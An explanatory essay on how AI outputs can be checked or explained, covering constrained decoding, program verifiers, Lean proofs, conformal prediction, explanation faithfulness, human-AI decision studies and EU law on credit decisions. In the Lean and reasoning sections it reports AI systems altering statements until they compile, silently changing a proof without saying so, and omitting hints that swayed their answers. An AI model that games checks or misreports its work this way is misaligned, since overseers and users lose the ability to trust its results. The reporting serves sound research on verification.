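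Suppose the lender has a language model read applications and fill in two fields, "open default" (yes or no) and "decision" (approve or decline). The grammar can enforce the lender's rule by allowing only "decline" after a "yes" in the first field. No finished record can then contain both "yes" and "approve". But the model fills in the first field too, and the grammar can't check it against the application. If the model writes "no" for an applicant who has a default, it can still approve the loan. The lender could close this gap by copying the first field from its own records, and the guarantee would then be as reliable as those records.

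Constraints can also change an output's content. If the model assigns 60% probability to "unclear", 30% to "approve" and 10% to "decline", but the grammar allows only the last two, the system approves 75% of the time. The record does not show that the model's most likely answer was "unclear".

Kanghee Park and colleagues described a less obvious distortion in 2024. Suppose a model is equally likely to start with "approve" or "decline", and the format then requires a reason from a fixed list. Without this constraint, the model would give a listed reason 99% of the time after "decline" but only 1% of the time after "approve", so 99% of the unconstrained outputs that fit the format would start with "decline". Constrained decoding still produces "approve" half the time, because it chooses the first word without accounting for how unlikely a listed reason is to follow.

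### Type checkers and program verifiers

If the output is a program, a checker can prove some properties of its behaviour on every input. A type checker proves that each operation receives the right kind of data, so that a function meant to return "approve" or "decline" doesn't return a date. It doesn't prove that the function makes the right decisions, since a function that approves everybody would also pass. Niels Mündler and colleagues (2025) built type checking into the decoding of TypeScript code and cut compilation errors by more than half.

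A program verifier such as Dafny can prove more. The programmer attaches a condition to the function, such as "if the applicant has an open default, the result is 'decline'". The verifier then turns the code and the condition into queries for an SMT solver, as in the lending example. Code that approves anyone with an income or collateral fails this check, and adding "and no open default" to its approval test fixes it.

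A function that declines everyone also passes, so the lender needs a fuller condition, such as "approve exactly those applicants who have an income or collateral and no open default". This condition is about as long as the program and just as likely to contain a mistake. If a language model writes both, it can misread the instructions and make the same mistake in each, so that the program satisfies the condition but both are wrong. In VERINA, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote a sound and complete specification only about half the time. Newer models may well do better, but the verifier can't detect this kind of error, however rarely it occurs.

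### Mathematical proofs in Lean

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, so Lean is well suited to work by AI systems. A user still has to confirm that the proof adds no axioms of its own and doesn't contain the keyword "sorry", which stands in for a missing argument.

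On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors.

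OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. Nobody had checked most of the other manuscripts, so three out of 722 isn't an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found that seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or fixable, but he also expects errors, possibly serious, in some of the proofs.

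An earlier test, First Proof, gives an error rate for proofs written without Lean. Eleven mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten, and that two held up under expert review. The test took place in early 2026 with much weaker systems than the one behind the October manuscripts, so the error rate of eight in ten doesn't carry over. The result does suggest that a confident tone is poor evidence of a correct proof.

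### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

A Lean proof establishes the theorem as written in Lean. Someone has to check that this matches the theorem in the paper, because Lean checks only that the statement is well-formed and that the proof proves it.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses as an example the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is nonempty. Lean accepts this version as well formed, but it is false, since a function has no maximum on an empty set. People should at least notice this mistake when they can't prove the Lean version.

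Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. *Discover and Prove* (2026) lists three that recur in benchmarks of competition problems: the formal statement already contains the answer, covers only part of the claim, or adds premises that human contestants don't get. Contradictory premises are the extreme case, because any conclusion follows from them. For example, "Every applicant with C = 1 and C = 0 is declined" holds for any lending model, including the one that breaks the lender's rule.

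Such errors are common. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, *The Faithfulness Gap* reports that 19% of machine-made formal statements changed the meaning of the original. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, accepted a translation only if it compiled in Lean and two language models from different families both judged it faithful. One AI agent's success rate was 29.5 percentage points lower by this standard than by compilation alone. People reviewed all the rejected statements and confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 of those points.

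Feedback from Lean accounted for most of the agent's gain in compiled statements, but nearly half of that gain failed the stricter standard. This makes sense because the agent uses error messages to get a statement accepted, and it can do that by changing the statement's meaning. Approval by the two judges doesn't prove that a translation is faithful either. They agreed with the majority of human reviewers in 91.5% of cases, and they mostly erred by rejecting faithful translations.

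*LeanSide* (2026) describes the same problem in a system that translates students' written proofs into Lean to check them. Experts judged 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) unfaithfully translated, compared with 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%). Unfaithful translations were therefore about ten times as common among the steps that a checker most needs to catch. In a typical case, a student forgot to transpose a matrix, so the sizes no longer matched and the statement wouldn't compile. The system changed the step until it compiled, despite an instruction to preserve the student's meaning.

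In *Updates*, the blogger gasstationmanager (2026) recommends keeping theorem statements in a separate directory and using tools to confirm that an AI-written proof proves exactly those statements. A reviewer can then skip the proof and read only the statements and the definitions they use.

### Whether the written proof is the one Lean checked

Even with the right theorem, the Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked for the argument in Lean. The theorem is that

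$$p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 \ge 0 \quad \text{for } x \ge -1$$

The written proof wrongly factorises p as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model used the correct one in its Lean translation without mentioning the change, and the translation compiled. A reader who saw only that it compiled would conclude that the written proof was correct.

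In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published Lean code with it. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the code and found similar differences. In one lemma, the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the corresponding Lean theorem requires m + 5. The Lean theorem assumes more, so it doesn't establish the paper's lemma. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ.

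Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen believes that the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch makes little difference to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but it matters to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma, because the Lean code is no evidence for that version. Like a post-hoc explanation, the written proof can be wrong about how the result follows even when the result is right.

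They also prove that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities in mathematical prose in every case. Like the NP-completeness of network verification, this result is about the general problem, so it doesn't prevent a person from checking a particular translation.

### Translating a policy into logic

Companies want to check ordinary answers in this way, such as a chatbot's statements about who qualifies for a loan. Usually, a language model first translates the written policy into logical rules, which a person ideally reviews. Each of the chatbot's answers is then translated as well, and a solver tests it against the rules.

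Suppose the lender's policy reads "approve applicants with an income or collateral and no open default". This can mean (A or B) and not C, or it can mean A or (B and not C). An applicant with an income and an open default is declined under the first reading and approved under the second, so someone who knows the policy has to choose the reading. Under the first reading, the solver handles three possible answers as follows.

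| Chatbot's answer | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "You have collateral, so you qualify" | an applicant with B = 1 whom the policy declines | finds (0,1,1), so the answer doesn't follow |
| "You have collateral and no open default, so you qualify" | an applicant with B = 1 and C = 0 whom the policy declines | none exists, so the answer is proved |
| "You have an open default, but your income is enough" | an applicant with A = 1 and C = 1 whom the policy approves | none exists, so the answer contradicts the policy |

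The solver is as reliable here as in the earlier examples, but the translation of what people write is a weak point. If a customer mentions a house and a payment missed last month, the translator has to classify the missed payment as an open default or not. If it wrongly sets C to 0, the solver will correctly prove from a false premise that the customer qualifies.

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (2025), Sam Bayless and colleagues at Amazon reduce this risk by translating each answer several times and testing whether the translations are logically equivalent. They report soundness above 99%, meaning the system almost never called an invalid statement valid. Although the system uses a solver, this figure is statistical evidence because it was measured on test questions, and the result could be worse on another policy. Repeated translation helps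 only if the errors are independent. If each of three translations has a 10% chance of being wrong, all three will be wrong 0.1% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when the same vague word misleads all three.

### Conformal prediction

Many requirements, such as the truth of a biography, cannot be usefully translated into logic, but people can judge individual cases. *Conformal prediction* uses a set of judged cases to give a statistical guarantee about the next one. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies it to factual claims. With 99 cases and a permitted error rate of 10%, a version of the method works as follows.

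1. Let the model answer 99 questions and split each answer into separate claims.
2. Give each claim a confidence, for instance the share of repeated answers to the same question that agree with it.
3. Have people mark each claim true or false.
4. For each answer, record the highest confidence of any false claim, or 0 if there is none. This is the answer's score.
5. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
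6. In each new answer, delete every claim whose confidence isn't above the threshold.

For example, an answer might contain three true claims with confidences of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.4, and a false one with a confidence of 0.7. The answer's score is 0.7. Any threshold of 0.7 or higher removes the false claim, but also removes the true claim at 0.4.

The number 90 comes from counting the new answer along with the others. It has a score too, although nobody knows it yet. If all 100 answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 (leaving ties aside). It is at or below the threshold exactly when its rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%, and in that case the deletion removes all the false claims. For n cases and an error rate of α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

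$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With only eight cases and α = 0.1, k would be 9, so no recorded score is high enough and the method has to delete everything.

An empty answer contains no false claims, so a correctness guarantee means little unless we also know what share of the claims was kept. Mohri and Hashimoto report that their method guarantees 80 to 90% correctness and keeps most of the original output on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics problems. Maxon Rubin-Toles and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to reasoning, where a step can be wrong because it depends on a deleted one. On mathematics problems, they reached 90% correctness while keeping at least 80% of the claims.

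The 90% is an average over all questions, so the rate for some kinds of question can be much lower. Suppose 80% of a lender's customers ask about salaried income and 20% about self-employment. If 2.5% of the filtered answers to the first group and 40% of those to the second contain a false claim, the overall rate is 0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 10%. This meets the guarantee, even though only 60% of the answers about self-employment are free of false claims. John Cherian, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès made this criticism in 2024 and developed methods with guarantees that adapt to the topic. Calibrating each group separately also works, but each group then needs its own judged cases.

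The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. If a lender judges 99 answers once and keeps the resulting threshold, the true success rate depends on which answers it judged, and varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. With 999 answers, the standard deviation falls to about 1 point.

Exchangeability fails if the new questions differ systematically from the calibration questions. This happens when customers start asking about a new product, when the company updates the model, or when someone rephrases a question until the answer contains the claim they want. The method can't detect the failure because it has no data on which new answers are wrong. The guarantee also relies on the unproved assumption that people judge claims correctly. If reviewers accept false claims that sound right, the guarantee covers only whether reviewers would accept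 a claim, not whether it is true.

### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model can also write a post-hoc explanation of its own answer when asked, but the way it generates the explanation doesn't ensure that the explanation matches the computation that produced the answer.

Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, measured the gap using over 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions and 428,000 explanations from two small Llama models. They used LIME and a form of Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each word of the question influenced the answer and how much it influenced the explanation. The rank correlation between the two would be 1 if they ranked the words identically. For the 8-billion-parameter model on commonsense questions, it averaged 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with Integrated Gradients. The correlation was about the same for right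 and wrong answers, so a high correlation isn't a sign that the answer is correct.

The low figures are hard to interpret, partly because the two methods differ so much. Training the models for a higher correlation under one method didn't improve it under the other. A good explanation may also depend on words that had no influence on the answer, since writing a paragraph is a different task from choosing an option.

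Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used a more direct test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a professor favours one option, and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. That reasoning comes before the answer, so it isn't strictly post-hoc, and both models date from early 2025. But the researchers knew that the hint had changed the answer, which an attribution can't establish.

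Like an attention map, a stated reason can suggest what to test. If a model's stated reason for approving a loan is the applicant's steady income, the lender can delete the income from the application and run the model again. If the model still approves the loan, the income wasn't necessary for the decision, although it may have been one of several facts that were each enough.

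## Which evidence serves developers, auditors and affected people

A lender's developers can test its model by deleting the income from an application and running the model again. An auditor needs different evidence, and so does a refused applicant, who usually can't run the model.

### Four people who need different things

Developers mostly look for faults that nobody has described yet. A solver can't help find these, because it checks only written requirements. An explanation doesn't need a requirement, and one exposed the faulty newsgroup classifier by highlighting the word "Posting". Explanations can mislead, but a developer can check a lead by changing the input and rerunning the model, so a false lead wastes little time. Faults that no explanation points to are a bigger problem. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 18 of the 34 respondents gave debugging as a goal of their explanations,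 20 gave understanding patterns in data, and only three mentioned compliance with regulations.

An auditor who knows the requirement can check the lender's model's decisions without explaining them. An auditor without access to the model's formula has to test it. If the model declines all of about 3,000 randomly chosen applicants with an open default, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that it approves fewer than one such applicant in a thousand. An auditor with the formula can use a solver to try to prove that the model meets the requirement. Explanations become useful when the auditor has found a violation and wants to know its cause.

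Neither kind of evidence helps a refused applicant much. Suppose the lender has repaired its model and proved that it never approves anyone with an open default. The applicant (1,0,1) has an income, no collateral and a default on record, but the default belongs to someone else with the same name. The refusal is a mistake even though the proof is correct, because the proof doesn't check whether C = 1 is accurate. To contest the refusal, the applicant has to learn that the lender recorded a default and that it affected the decision.

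Often a fourth person, such as a loan officer or a doctor, sees the model's output and makes the final decision. They need to know when the output is wrong so they can overrule it.

| Who asks | Question | Evidence that answers it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | What might be wrong that nobody has thought of? | Attributions, attention maps and counterfactuals, each followed by a rerun | Faults that none of them points to |
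| Developer | Does this output depend on this feature? | Changing the feature and rerunning the model | Other inputs and other sizes of change |
| Auditor | Does the model ever break this rule? | A counterexample, or a proof over a stated domain | Whether the rule is the right one; inputs outside the domain |
| Auditor | How often does it break the rule? | Random tests with a confidence limit | Rare failures; a different population |
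| Applicant | Did the lender use correct facts about me? | A list of the data used, with their values | Whether the model treats those facts fairly |
| Applicant | Which facts were enough for the refusal? | A proven sufficient reason | Other reasons that were also enough |
| Applicant | What would have changed the result? | A counterfactual, checked on the real model | Whether the change is possible and a later model will accept it |
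| Loan officer | Should I follow this output? | The model's record on similar cases | Whether this case is an exception |

### Whether explanations improve decisions

Researchers have studied the last of these situations most. In a typical experiment, one group sees the model's output and another sees the same output with an explanation, and the researchers compare how well the two groups decide.

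On average, adding explanations to a model's predictions does little to improve people's task performance. Felix Haag's 2025 meta-analysis of classification tasks, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, found that people did better with an explained model than with no model, but that the explanations weren't the decisive reason. The type of explanation made almost no difference to the results, but a study's risk of bias did. An earlier meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues (2022) also found no effect of explanations beyond that of the predictions alone.

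Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. Providing explanations of the AI's output made no significant difference.

Explanations can help people when the model is right and mislead them when it is wrong, which can leave an average effect near zero. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues had about 1,600 online workers judge the sentiment of beer and book reviews or answer logic questions from law-school admission tests. Explanations made the workers more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sunnie Kim and colleagues found the same for language models in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered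 experiment in which 308 participants answered factual questions. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

A short calculation shows how this can still raise accuracy. Suppose a decision has two options, the model is right with probability p, and the explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong outputs alike by d. People's accuracy then changes by

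$$p\,d - (1-p)\,d = d\,(2p-1)$$

If an explanation raises acceptance of a model's right and wrong outputs equally, by 5 percentage points, its effect on users' accuracy depends on how often the model is right. Accuracy rises by 3 points if the model is right 80% of the time, stays the same if it is right half the time, and falls by 2 points if it is right only 30% of the time. Such an explanation helps only when the model is usually right, and telling people to follow the model would have the same effect. To help people find errors, an explanation has to raise acceptance of right outputs more than of wrong ones.

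Expertise doesn't seem to protect doctors from being misled by a biased model. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Sarah Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 US clinicians to diagnose the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Their accuracy without AI was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if a heat map showed which parts of the X-ray influenced the prediction. A deliberately biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them.

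Those heat maps could have warned the clinicians, because they highlighted areas unrelated to the diagnosis. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave more than a third of the harm from the biased model in place.

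*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), by Gaole He, Nilay Aishwarya and Ujwal Gadiraju, reports a study in which 306 people were given a task involving loan applications. Some saw a dashboard of explanations, and others could ask for explanations in a chat. The people with the chat understood the system better and trusted it more, but both groups relied on it too much, especially when a language model ran the chat. The researchers suspect that explanations make people think they understand more than they do.

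Trust is a poor measure of an explanation. Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis (2025) found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies, but this is beneficial only if people's trust depends on whether the model deserves it.

### How people misread explanations

Researchers have studied applicants less, and most studies use volunteers who imagine being refused. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues (2023) described loan decisions to 267 people. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured perceived fairness, so it doesn't show whether a wrongly refused applicant would have found the error.

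People's ratings of counterfactuals don't always match how much they learn from them. Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) ran four experiments with 731 participants on judgements about drink-driving and chemical safety, comparing counterfactuals ("if you had drunk less, you would have been under the limit") with plain causes ("because you drank a lot"). Participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful, but predicted the AI's decisions no better with them. However, counterfactuals improved participants' own decisions more than plain causes did.

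The reader's background also changed the results. People judged more accurately in the familiar domain of drink-driving than in the unfamiliar one when the AI was right, but less accurately when it was wrong. An evaluator who tests an explanation on one group of readers, with a model that is mostly right, may therefore learn little about how other readers will cope with the model's mistakes.

In two experiments with 364 people, Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn (2022) found that after seeing counterfactuals for an AI's predictions, participants were more likely to believe that the features mentioned were causes in the real world. However, a model may use a feature only because it is correlated with the outcome. A note explaining the difference between correlation and causation weakened the effect. A lender could therefore tell an applicant that collateral would have changed the decision and add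 that this doesn't mean collateral makes anyone better at repaying.

Specialists misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 more about SHAP plots and the curves of additive models. Many trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the plots showed. The study had no comparison group working without explanations, so it doesn't show that the tools made their work worse. Still, the findings make it risky to assume that developers will treat an attribution only as a lead to investigate. In the more recent survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of 34 respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 18 had chosen their method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented.

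### What EU data protection law requires

In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union clarified the law on refused applicants in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that she was creditworthy.

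The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Lawyers had long disputed whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, and the EU's Court of Justice held that it does. Even if the model is complex, the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand and contest the decision.

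The Court named no method, but it said that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the woman to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. For the applicant (1,0,1) under the original lending model, such an explanation would be "with collateral, or without the open default, we would have approved the loan".

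The words "actually applied" make faithfulness part of the duty. A merely plausible account of the decision wouldn't meet it, and an explanation based on a surrogate model might not either, if the surrogate gives a different result from the real model. The Court said the credit agency also had to explain how the actual assessment came to differ from the result it had given the woman.

The judgment gives companies some discretion in choosing counterfactuals. It doesn't specify a distance measure or a number of alternatives, or require a check that the applicant could make the change. It also doesn't require the alternative to remain valid after the model changes.

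The woman also wanted to check that the information was accurate. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed giving her the formula, her value for each factor and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after her own. This is closer to the evidence an auditor needs, and disclosing it conflicts with trade secrets and other people's privacy. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that a company claiming a trade secret must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the interests, so an official may see evidence that the applicant doesn't.

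In the US, Regulation B requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the specific principal reasons. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method of explanation.

### What the EU AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act has separate rules for organisations that deploy an AI system and for people affected by it. Under Article 13, the developer of a high-risk system must make it transparent enough for the deploying organisation to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and risks. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, only the bank can rely on this article, not its applicants.

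Under Article 86, those applicants can ask the deploying organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, which includes credit scoring, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

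The Article 86 right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR still governs a fully automated loan refusal. Article 86 adds most when a loan officer makes the decision after seeing a model's score. "The main elements of the decision" could then include facts the model never received, and no attribution or proof about the model would cover those.

Neither article names SHAP, counterfactuals or any other method, and neither requires a formal proof. Bordt and colleagues read the 2021 draft of Article 13 as a duty to be transparent about how a system works, which need not mean providing an explanation in the computer science sense. That reading still seems fair, but the draft had no equivalent of Article 86.

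The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, changed the dates when it came into force in July 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the high-risk rules, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems in Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so on its wording it has applied since 2 August 2026. Few people may be able to use it yet, because the Omnibus did postpone the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. The amended Article 111, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk rules apply, unless the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, that exempts every private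 lender's current system. Courts may read these provisions differently, and the GDPR right doesn't depend on them.

The Omnibus gives the European Commission's AI Office wider powers over the systems it supervises. The Office may order companies to provide access to their systems and explanations of them. An auditor with access can test an explanation against the system, which an applicant usually can't do.

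### Opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues make the strongest argument against explanations for applicants, which is that a bank can pick whichever valid explanation suits it. They don't object to explanations in what they call cooperative contexts, such as debugging and scientific research, where the provider and the recipient of the explanation want the same thing.

They argue that checking the explanation doesn't solve the problem. An outside examiner with little access can test only whether an explanation is consistent with the decision, while one with more access can test the decisions directly and no longer needs the explanation. They conclude that a society unwilling to leave such choices to the company would have to forbid black-box models for these decisions and use interpretable ones.

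The second half of this argument holds for auditors but not for applicants. Even if an audit finds that a model is accurate and breaks no rule, an applicant whose record wrongly includes someone else's default still needs to know about it. Even an explanation chosen by the bank can reveal such an error if it has to list the data used.

A regulator could also limit the bank's freedom to choose which explanation it gives. It could fix the distance measure and the background data, or let the applicant decide which feature to free first when the bank computes a sufficient reason. For the lending model, it could require the bank to provide every counterfactual that changes one feature. This requirement works best for small models, since a model with hundreds of features may have far too many such counterfactuals to list.

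### Models that need no separate explanation

Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), where she recommends that decisions about people rely on models simple enough to read. She argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful, because it would then be equivalent to the model and nobody would need the model. Her best-known example is a short list of rules that uses age, sex and the number of earlier offences to predict re-arrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used.

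Her argument about faithfulness shows that an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out, but not that what remains is wrong. For example, the statement "Income and collateral guarantee approval" leaves out most of the lending model but is provably true.

The practical argument is stronger, at least for tabular data such as loan applications. In Kumar's earthquake study, the unconstrained additive model, whose curves people can read, was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the boosted trees. It broke all four requirements, so readable models need checking too, but they can be much easier to check. Anyone can add up the lending model's score for (1,1,1) and see the violation, and a refused applicant could recalculate the decision without relying on the lender's choice of explanation.

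People don't always notice errors in a model they can read, though. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used two or eight features, and only some participants saw its weights. Those who saw a two-feature model's weights could better predict its estimates, but were no better at following them when that would have helped. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

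Some tasks also lack an interpretable model. Moshkovitz, Rudin and colleagues prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but say that nobody knows how to build interpretable large language models. Post-hoc methods are often the only ones available for these models.

Rudin also proposes a more modest rule that a company using a black box must report the accuracy of interpretable alternatives. A lender would then have to show what it gains from the black box. The rule wouldn't force anyone to give up a model that performs much better.

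### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of more than 40 researchers, propose in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* to stop explaining black boxes to users. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on a record of correct outputs. Users need reliance, they argue, and can have it without knowing how the model works. They want experts to certify AI systems by testing predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

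What they call verification yields statistical evidence about performance. Unlike formal verification, it may miss a rare failure that a solver would find, but it can cover properties that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a diagnosis was right.

The results on decision-making support part of Afroogh and colleagues' case. If explanations persuade people to accept wrong outputs as well as right ones, knowing the model's accuracy on similar patients may help a doctor more. But certification can't replace an explanation for a loan applicant. A certificate that a model is right for 95% of applicants doesn't show whether a particular refusal is among the other 5%, and the applicant has a legal right to know how the lender reached it. Testing can't replace explanations for developers either, because someone has to think of what to test. Afroogh and colleagues accept that the tools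 are useful for debugging, and criticize explanations meant to win users' trust.

### Firmer foundations

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue instead that researchers should define what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it succeeds before they invent more methods. They used a language model to answer questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve and 11% included a user study. These percentages are approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' own on 88% of a sample of 25.

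In the same survey, 26 of the 34 respondents said that explanations had helped them moderately or significantly, which suggests that even imperfect tools can be useful. But these were the respondents' own impressions, and the experiments on counterfactuals found that people often think explanations help them more than they actually do.

A better objection is that, historically in machine learning, methods that worked came first and theory followed. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, because predictions got better, and that explainability has none. For people who decide with a model's help, controlled experiments could provide one by testing whether those who see an explanation catch more of the model's errors than those who see only its output. The equivalent test for applicants would be to plant errors in their records and count how many they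 find.
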